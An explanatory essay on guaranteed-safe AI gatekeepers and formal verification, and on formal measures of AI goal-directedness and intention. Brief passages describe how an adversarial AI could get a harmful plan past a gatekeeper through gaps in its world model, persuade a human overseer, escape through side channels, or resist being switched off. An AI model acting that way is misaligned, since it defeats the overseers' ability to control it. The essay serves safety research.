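| Environment model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
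| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proved bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier searches some of the possible cases and uses a formula to calculate how much is left unsearched. At level 9, it proves a bound on the probability of failure, which they consider sufficient even if nobody can read the proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check it.

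A high level for the environment model doesn't make a theorem informative. The theorem that the mouse's y is positive whenever x is positive is at level 5 because it holds in every possible room, but it does so only because it doesn't mention a room. One system can also use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it.

### A gatekeeper for the mouse

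A gatekeeper is a program that lets a plan run only if it comes with a valid proof that the probability of harm is below a set bound. Suppose the cheese is on a table, and an AI that nobody understands plans the mouse's route. In the environment model, each move along the table's edge has a 0.1 per cent chance of making the mouse fall, whatever happened before. The specification is that the total chance of a fall is at most 1 per cent.

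1. The AI submits a route of four moves, all along the edge, together with a proof.
2. The proof uses the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. Here that is 4 × 0.1, or 0.4 per cent.
3. The gatekeeper checks that the proof is about this route, this model and this specification, and then checks every line.
4. If the proof is valid, the mouse runs the route. Otherwise it stays where it is.

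For a route with 20 moves along the edge, the chance of a fall in the model is about 2 per cent. No valid proof exists, so the mouse does not move. The proof does not depend on why the AI chose a route. Even if the AI wanted a fall, the chance of one on the first route would still be no more than 0.4 per cent, provided the model is right.

The model could also be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1 per cent, four steps add another 0.4 per cent to the risk, bringing it to 0.8 per cent, which is still acceptable. Over 1,000 steps, however, the lower bound on the probability of safety is only about 0.37.

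It is also hard to know ε when an AI chooses the plans. Suppose the model leaves out a greasy patch that lies on one route in a thousand. If someone picked routes at random, the model would be wrong about 0.1 per cent of them. An AI that knew about the grease and wanted the mouse to fall would pick that route every time. The guarantee is therefore independent of the AI's goals only if the model is right about every plan the AI might submit. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about specifications. A measurable stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

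Small risks also accumulate over many plans, as they do over the rewrites of a self-modifying program. If each of a hundred routes carries an independent 0.4 per cent risk of a fall, the chance of at least one fall is about 33 per cent. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that only a "trivial for-loop" separates a tool that recommends actions from an agent, because someone can keep asking for the next action and carrying it out. The bound therefore has to cover the whole period of use, not each plan separately. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a related test of AI agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete tasks safely.

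### More than one model

Now suppose people realise the whole edge might be greasy. They have two theories: either the edge is dry and each move has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a fall, or it is greasy and each move has a 2 per cent chance. For the four-move route, the bound on the chance of a fall is 0.4 per cent on the first theory and 8 per cent on the second.

If people think there is a 5 per cent chance of grease, they can take the Bayesian approach and average the two bounds, weighted by probability. This gives 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.78 per cent, so the route is acceptable. But if the edge is greasy, the bound on the risk is 8 per cent, however unlikely the grease seemed. If people have no basis for giving grease a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, they can require a proof under both theories, and the route then fails.

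Bengio favours a cautious rule between these two, in which the gatekeeper uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If "plausible" means a probability above 1 per cent, the greasy theory counts at first, at 5 per cent, and the gatekeeper rejects the route. Suppose people then test the mouse on 200 moves along the edge, with a net underneath, and it never falls. That would happen about 82 per cent of the time on a dry edge and 1.8 per cent of the time on a greasy one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of grease drops to about 0.1 per cent, so the gatekeeper accepts the route.

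Misleading evidence can rule out a true theory, but the chance of this is limited. If the edge is greasy, the chance that the probability of grease ever falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent is at most 1 in 5, the ratio of the two numbers. (On average, the reciprocal of a true theory's probability doesn't grow as evidence comes in, so it can't often become five times as large.) A threshold of 0.1 per cent lowers that limit to 1 in 50, but the gatekeeper stays cautious for longer.

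This mathematics assumes that the true theory is on the list. If the real danger is a cat, we learn nothing about it from 200 safe moves made with no cat in the room. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation for anything more complicated than a table edge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the probabilities of a huge number of theories. They expect its estimates to approach the correct values with more training, but any decision has to be made after a finite amount of training, when the error can only be estimated.

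### Proofs for drones and DNA

*Provably safe systems* makes much stronger claims. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and that their approach is the only one that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Their main mechanism is the "provable contract", under which secure hardware acts only after checking a proof that the action obeys certain rules.

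They apply this to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Any one of several checks could stop the attack. The AI would not release a design unless it was provably safe for humans, data centres would run only certified AI programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without safety proofs of their own.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached. Most of the powerful systems people deploy would then be such code, so their plan doesn't involve verifying large neural networks. This deals with one of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. But the plan assumes that someone can turn what a network has learned into ordinary code without losing much of its ability.

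They also argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, but a proof of impossibility covers only what its model includes. To counter hardware attacks such as rowhammer, the 2024 proposal would extend the proofs to the physics and use sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson thinks nobody is close to proving that a drone can't crash, because such a proof would already be worth a lot of money and none exists. Engineers formally checked the software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the check covered only the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis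 Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

Dickson's main example is DNA. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, you would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. You would also have to measure the body's starting state. Researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

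Part of the answer is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an AI that would verify whether the risk from a DNA sequence is below a bound, and Dickson's objection applies to that. But they also mention synthesisers that provably can't make the pathogens on a list. That property is about strings of letters, so proving it doesn't require simulating a body. The proof wouldn't cover a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

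Another reply is that the relevant physics is known. Nobody needs a theory of quantum gravity to predict what a computer will do, and a specification can require that a machine stay within conditions where the known laws are accurate. This addresses uncertainty about the laws but not about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics, and that people must infer those facts from data.

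Omohundro argues that people should build software, hardware and even social mechanisms that a specified class of adversaries provably can't break, rather than try to predict whatever systems happen to exist. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for uses in safety. The forecast has come true, but so far the resulting proofs have mostly been about software, which, unlike the human body, can be designed to be easy to verify.

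The 2024 proposal also gives two general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a gatekeeper has to bound the harm from every plan it allows. The AI's model may also be inside a network that nobody can interpret. The second reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit so that people can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't make the resulting guarantee strong.

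Hatfield-Dodds concludes that verification belongs in the portfolio of safety methods but that its supporters should avoid over-claiming. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio, in which partial successes such as verified remote off-switches are useful even if the more ambitious plans fail.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as director, to put these ideas into practice. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

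The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for building models and proofs, but it cancelled the funding round shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA focused on the tools instead, and broadened their scope from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

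By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a rewritten plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million intended for training AI had moved to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where the HACMS trials had shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers. It plans to extend this work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

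*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the first projects under the new plan. Keystone will build verified software for the servers that run language models. Among other things, such software must keep one customer's queries separate from another's when both use the same processor. In its call for such projects, ARIA wrote that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

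As AI takes over the search for proofs, the specifications and assumptions become the main things people have to trust, and the programme wants AI to help write those too. Ammann writes that how much use people can make of AI therefore "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and lists this among the programme's open questions. An AI that wanted to get a bad plan past the gatekeeper could try leaving something out of the environment model, and human auditors would have to notice the omission.

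### Verifying what the AI writes

Dougherty, who had given up on proofs about trained networks, defends a narrower use of gatekeepers, in which the AI may affect the world only by submitting code. Each piece must come with a proof that it meets a specification from the people in charge. People can write down exactly what they want from a function that takes an input and returns an output, such as one that sorts a list. Dougherty thinks this is much harder for code that acts on things outside itself, and cites *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Mike Dodds of the software company Galois.

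Dougherty does not claim that the AI itself is correct, and expects that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could still escape through side channels. Dougherty is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, and that people can use the time in between to secure the software on which everything else depends. Proofs would be one imperfect layer of defence among several. Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than rely on such layers.

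Other work shows the same change of aim. Dougherty's newsletter on guaranteed safe AI is now called *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* (2025). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and argues that proving only the properties people can define would still leave far fewer weaknesses for AI agents to exploit.

This version is much easier to carry out, and it keeps the main advantage of the original. A proof that a program never reads another customer's data holds whether a friendly or a hostile AI wrote the program. But if an AI writes a program that recommends news stories, the proof might show that the program never crashes or leaks a password without showing how the stories affect readers.

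### People in the environment model

A model can sometimes include people without predicting what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier prove the plan safe for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian is 12 metres from a car's path and can't move faster than 3 metres a second. They need at least four seconds to reach the path, so if the car can stop in three, it won't hit them there, whatever they decide to do.

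Guaranteeing an AI's effects is much harder when it acts by talking to people. Suppose the AI on the table can't move the mouse but can send messages to its owner, who can. If the model allows the owner to do anything, the owner might push the mouse off the table after any message, so the gatekeeper has to block every message. If the model rules that out, every message passes, including one that would persuade the owner to do it. To be both safe and useful, a gatekeeper needs a theory of people's minds that predicts which messages would persuade which people. Dickson adds that nobody knows in advance whether someone will email a chatbot's answer to a friend or put it in a political speech.

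Long-run effects raise the same difficulty, because they depend on the decisions of many people. They may also require a different kind of specification, since some harms are likely whatever the AI does. Ammann suggests limiting how much the AI raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If an epidemic has a 30 per cent chance of getting worse without a plan and a 31 per cent chance with it, the specification applies to the difference of one percentage point. The model then has to be accurate about both futures, and an error of two points in either could change whether the plan meets the specification. For models of epidemics or economies, Ammann says, the programme may have to verify consistency instead of correctness, which is close to what Smith thought proofs about programs establish.

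Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the specification that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier wouldn't need a model of the listener, but it would need a reliable way to look inside the chatbot and find out what it believes.

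## What would make it true that a system has a goal?

The second approach models the system itself as an agent with beliefs and goals. To prove that a chatbot believes something, or that a mouse is trying to reach the cheese, we must first define "believes" and "trying". One family of definitions uses only what a system does and what it would do in other circumstances, not its internal states.

These definitions owe a lot to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the "physical stance", you predict its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the "intentional stance", you treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act to satisfy its desires, given its beliefs. For example, you can predict that a good chess player will make a strong move without knowing anything about the player's neurons. On Dennett's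 view, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal if saying so helps us predict what it does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. If you say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, you still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is the easier way to predict it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead, a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

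### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" description gives the output for each input. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for it. An observer gives each kind of description a starting probability of one half, divides that among the particular devices and goals, and updates by Bayes' rule:

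P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under all the agent descriptions taken together, and D is its probability under all the device descriptions taken together.

Suppose the cheese is to the left or right of the mouse, which can turn either way. There are four possible devices (always left, always right, always towards the cheese and always away from it), and we give each a probability of 1/4. There are two possible goals, to reach the cheese and to avoid it, and we give each a probability of 1/2. Assume that agents never make mistakes. If we see the mouse turn towards the cheese on both sides, D is 1/4 and A is 1/2, so the probability that it is an agent is 2/3. It will stay at 2/3 for as long as the mouse keeps turning towards the cheese, because one device and one goal both fit that behaviour perfectly.

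The evidence can become overwhelming when there are more situations. Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where a device could be in 24 situations, with four possible moves in each, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. If all the rules were equally likely at first, and a system made the single best move for one of four goals in all 24 situations, the odds would be about 70 trillion to one in favor of its being an agent.

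The result depends on the starting probabilities, so two observers can watch the same behaviour and disagree. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition "relative".

### If actions had other effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is perfect for stopping the water, but the rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

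In their example, a live mouse on ice can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it goes left, with a probability of 0.3. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change and wants cheese will go left.

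Similar experiments can show whether the mouse seeks something as an end or only as a means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse cares only about cheese, it will stop adapting to changes in the ice. If it still adapts, it cares about where it is. Kenton and colleagues proved that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions in a system and the goals behind them. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to each change, and that the experimenter can make all the necessary changes and let the agents learn of them.

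The mechanical mouse fails this test. If someone swaps the wires to its wheels, the command to turn right makes it turn left, but its twelve numbers don't change, so it runs away from the cheese. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room, and about most AI systems that learned by trial and error and no longer change. But if the wires had been crossed from the start, training would have produced a network with the opposite signs. The training process therefore counts as an agent. This makes it harder to prove anything about goals from the weights alone, because much of the goal-directedness may belong to a process that has already finished.

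The definition can also overturn a safety argument. An earlier analysis proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which would seem to give it no reason to change those opinions. But if engineers fitted the model to past users' clicks, any change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the model's predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

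### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, went back to Dennett's idea and measured how much better you can predict a system's actions if you assume that it has a certain goal. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

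where s is the situation, d is the action the system takes in it, and n is the number of possible actions. The average is over the situations and actions that actually occur. A utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome, represents the goal. The term p(d | s) is the probability that a model agent with this goal would choose d, and it is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the expected utility of d. The number β represents competence. If it is 0, the model agent acts at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. This form makes the model agent as random as it can be for a given level of success, so it adds no other assumptions about how the agent behaves.

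Suppose a mouse turns towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

1. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to a turn towards the cheese. That requires β = ln 2.
2. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. For a coin toss it would be ln 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

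A mouse that always turns towards the cheese can be predicted perfectly with a very large β, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. The score measures the evidence that the mouse is after the cheese rather than turning at random. Since 0.69 is ln 2, each turn towards the cheese is twice as likely if the mouse is after the cheese, and ten such turns are 1,024 times as likely.

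In this setting the mechanical mouse never turns the wrong way, so it also scores 0.69 for "reach the cheese". It scores the same for "reach the source of the smell", because the cheese is the only thing that smells. Every turn leads to both or to neither, so the two goals have the same utilities. Their scores could differ only in a situation that separates the cheese from the smell.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for reaching it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that perfect failure is as unlikely to be an accident as perfect success. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

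One test of the measure used an agent that walks along a cliff in a 4 by 10 grid, with a wind that sometimes blows it towards the edge. The score fell towards 0 as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell as the target area grew, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. If nobody knows which goal to test, the method can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. That score stayed high when the target grew, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of it.

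The class must not include goals about the system's own actions, because any system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score for the goal of giving those responses. For example, a mouse that always turns right gets the highest possible score for the goal of turning right. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little by scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes.

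*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is without having to name its goal. The score is the probability of getting the system's behaviour by picking a goal at random and acting almost optimally for it, divided by the probability of getting that behaviour by picking a behaviour at random. In small artificial environments, systems with high scores tended to keep more places within reach and not to stay where they were.

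### Intended effects and side effects

An action usually has many effects, and only some of them are the reason for it. If someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one, most of us would say they intended to save the five and the death was a side effect. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from a simple test: you intend an outcome of an action if you would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

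*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the same fire. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the garage 3 and Alice's car 1. Lighting the fire gains him 10 − 3 − 1 = 6, and doing nothing gains him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would not light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1 and he would still light the fire. The loss of the car was therefore a side effect, although he knew it would happen.

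The simple test fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it for Sibella's sake if Rufus were going to die anyway, and for Rufus's sake if Sibella were, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Their full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if they were all going to happen anyway, would make some other action at least as good. Here that set contains both deaths.

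Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever applies the definition decide which alternatives count as "some other action". Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses their girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased their parents. Compared with not working, they intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, they intended only to impress her.

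Ward and colleagues found a different fault in the earlier definition. Suppose a video app benefits most when users fall asleep with it running, but it can't cause this. Under the earlier definition, the app intends people to "watch" in their sleep, and doesn't intend the viewing that its recommendations cause. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect. This definition also covers the steps towards a goal. If a robot can fetch coffee only by preventing people from switching it off, and it does so, it also intends to prevent them.

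This definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which is hard to find out for an AI. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, which checks whether the system acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They proved that the test agrees with the definition if the system always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and changes its choice only when it gains by doing so.

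Researchers applied the test to an AI trained on a version of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the player, the AI still ran to the right-hand end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An AI trained with coins in many places did change course.

The results were less clear for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it said yes. According to this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to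 make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence, which was supposed to change only the outcome, also made the danger easier to recognise.

The mechanical mouse has the same problem. If you give it a piece of cheese without changing the smells in the room, x stays the same and the mouse turns as before, so it did not intend to get cheese. If you put the cheese right under its nose, x drops to 0 and the mouse stops turning, which seems to reveal an intention, even though its network is the same in both cases.

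### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine what a system wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), they split an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which is what the system wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Here are four explanations of a mouse that always turns towards the cheese:

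| What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To get the cheese | It takes the best action |
| To avoid the cheese | It takes the worst action |
| Nothing | It follows the rule "turn towards the cheese" |
| To make exactly the turns it makes | It takes the best action |

All four predict the same turns in every situation, so no amount of watching can tell them apart. The theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

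Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Take the simplest explanation that fits. A program can run its planner on its reward to get the behaviour, and a few more lines turn that into "it wants nothing and follows this rule". So the empty explanation is never much longer than the simplest one. To get from "wants cheese, chooses well" to "hates cheese, chooses badly", you only need two minus signs. (This assumes a programming language in which such steps are short.)

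Armstrong and Mindermann also think that a sensible account of a real person would be more complicated than the empty ones, though they don't prove this. It would have to include every bias and its exact size. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

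The paper is about people, but its theorem also applies to any AI if nobody knows how good it is at getting what it wants. All four explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the planner stays the same, but their differences matter if it changes. If engineers improved the planner and left the reward alone, the first mouse would still run to the cheese and the second would run away.

A better reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann make themselves, is to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. People must already share some, because they often agree about what someone else wants. For the mouse, three would do:

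- It does better than chance at getting what it wants. This excludes the second explanation, and it is also the reason to put a minus sign on the MEG score of a mouse that runs away.
- Goals are about the world and not about the system's own actions. This excludes the fourth.
- A goal is worth attributing if it improves prediction by some stated amount. This decides between the first and the third, as the starting probabilities do for Orseau and colleagues.

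Nobody can prove these assumptions, but people can write them down next to the other premises, as Zave and Jackson did with W, and argue about them.

### Is it only in the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure such as MEG shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese or any piece. It may or may not be satisfied with mozzarella, with cheese it can't eat until tomorrow, or with the legal right to some cheese. Each description gives a different utility function, and many of them fit the same behaviour. Another argument is about situations with more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and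 a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. The usual single-agent models can't represent this, and models that can represent it need an amount of computation that grows exponentially.

Kenton and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. In their method, whether something counts as a goal depends on which variables the model contains. If you leave out the cheese but include the mouse's position, you will find that the mouse's goal is to be in a certain place.

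But a claim can be relative to a model without being arbitrary. A car's speed is also relative to something, usually the road, and two people who choose the road get the same figure. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that a measure of this kind makes the interpretation explicit by stating the candidate goals. It matters more whether the model still predicts the system's behaviour after someone changes the surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents in altered environments and on tasks with several goals. If "it wants the cheese" predicts what a mouse does when you move the cheese, block its path or change its wiring, you can rely on that description in similar cases, whether or not it is the only correct one.

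Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions prominently and use them only in suitable settings. But they would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch what happens.

### What a bound would mean

A definition like MEG can turn statements about goals into theorems. The proof is easy for the mechanical mouse. We already know that it turns right for every reading from 0.2 to 1, and left for the mirror-image readings. Adding bridging assumptions about the sensor and the wheels lets us prove that the mouse always reaches the cheese, so its score is 0.69.

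The score also depends on which situations occur in the room and what each action leads to there. If a draught made the sensor wrong half the time, the score for reaching the cheese would drop to 0 even though the network hadn't changed. So the second approach needs an environment model too, at least with this definition. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the calculation may take too much computing in complicated settings.

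For safety, an upper bound would be a more useful theorem. Suppose someone proves that a mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is below 0.05. If the mouse makes one choice between two directions, it reaches the cheese between about 34 and 66 per cent of the time. A low bound means that assuming the system is pursuing U, with any level of competence, hardly improves predictions of what it does in the situations the theorem covers.

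The mouse could still have another goal. If it always runs to a toy, and the toy is next to the cheese half the time, it scores 0 for cheese. It could also pursue the cheese only some of the time. If it goes straight for the cheese on three days out of ten and turns at random on the others, it reaches the cheese 65 per cent of the time and scores about 0.046, which satisfies the bound. It would score about 0.21 for a utility function that counted cheese only on those three days, but someone would have to think to test that function. An AI that pursued a dangerous goal only in rare situations could score far lower for that goal.

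A low score also doesn't mean that the outcome is unlikely. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random turns then do as well as any others, so the score for reaching the black hole is 0, even though the mouse reaches it every time. Similarly, an AI could cause a catastrophe even if a theorem showed that it wasn't pursuing one.

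MacDermott and colleagues think some of these gaps might close if researchers could work out the algorithm inside a network and see which outcomes it is directed at. In 2024 they considered that research too immature to rely on, so they measured behaviour instead.

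## Can a goal be read off the computation itself?

The behavioural definitions use only what a system does or would do. With a neural network, people can also look inside. Anyone who has the weights can see every number the network computes, change one in the middle of a run and watch what happens to the output. That can separate networks that behave alike, such as the mouse's original network and this one:

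y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

This network gives the same y as the original for every reading from −1 to 1, so the two must score the same on every behavioural measure. But the original has one pair of units for smell on the right and another for smell on the left, and this one doesn't. Before calling part of a network a belief or a goal, people need a way to show that the network has that part.

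### Swapping values between runs

In one sense, we know everything about how a network works, because we know all its weights. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) requires a simpler algorithm to meet a condition before it counts as a faithful description of those details rather than just a plausible story. There must be a mapping from the detailed mechanism to the simple one under which changes to either have matching effects. The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which you run the network on one input but replace some of its internal values with those from another input.

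A simple model of the mouse has one variable, "side of the cheese", and the mouse turns to that side. We can test it like this:

1. Run the original network on x = 0.6. Its four units give 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0, so y is 0.5 and the mouse turns right.
2. Run it on x = −0.6. The units give 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so y is −0.5.
3. Run it on 0.6 again, but replace the four values with those from the second run. Now y is −0.5 and the mouse turns left.

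The model predicts this, because setting its variable to "left" makes the mouse turn left. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the output depends on x only through the four units. Replacing all of them always gives the output for the other reading, so the alternative network would pass the same test.

In a more detailed model, the mouse follows the difference between two variables, the strength of the smell on the right and on the left. This model predicts that the smells will balance if we replace only the two units for the left. They do in the original network, since 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0. In the alternative network, replacing one of the two units gives −0.6 or 0.6. So the two-variable model fits the original network but not the alternative, at least if each variable must have its own units.

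For the mouse, a little algebra proves that the two-variable model predicts the output correctly for every possible swap. A claim about mechanism can therefore be a theorem, like the earlier claims about outputs. For a large network, researchers instead try a sample of swaps and report how often the output matches the simple model's prediction.

### A stone that works like a traffic light

Philosophers had already worried that such claims might be empty. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object implements any finite automaton, a machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a stone that gets steadily warmer in the sun would implement the same automaton as a traffic light that alternates between red and green. If "red" stands for the stone's temperatures in the first and third minutes, and "green" for those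 in the second and fourth, the stone goes from red to green to red to green. If nothing more is needed to carry out a computation, we learn nothing about a network from being told that it computes the side of the cheese.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a translation must also be right about what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had stopped the stone from warming in the second minute, the stone would have stayed "green", while the traffic light would still have changed. He found that this condition isn't enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial can still satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input. So he also required the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

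The two-variable test on the mouse meets both conditions. The swaps show what would have happened with other values, and each variable has its own units.

### Any network and any algorithm

In large networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept can be spread over many units. Researchers therefore translate the hidden values into new variables, swap those, and translate the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this goes wrong if every reversible translation is allowed, because any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that a network's hidden values always determine its input, and that each possible output can be produced by some hidden values.

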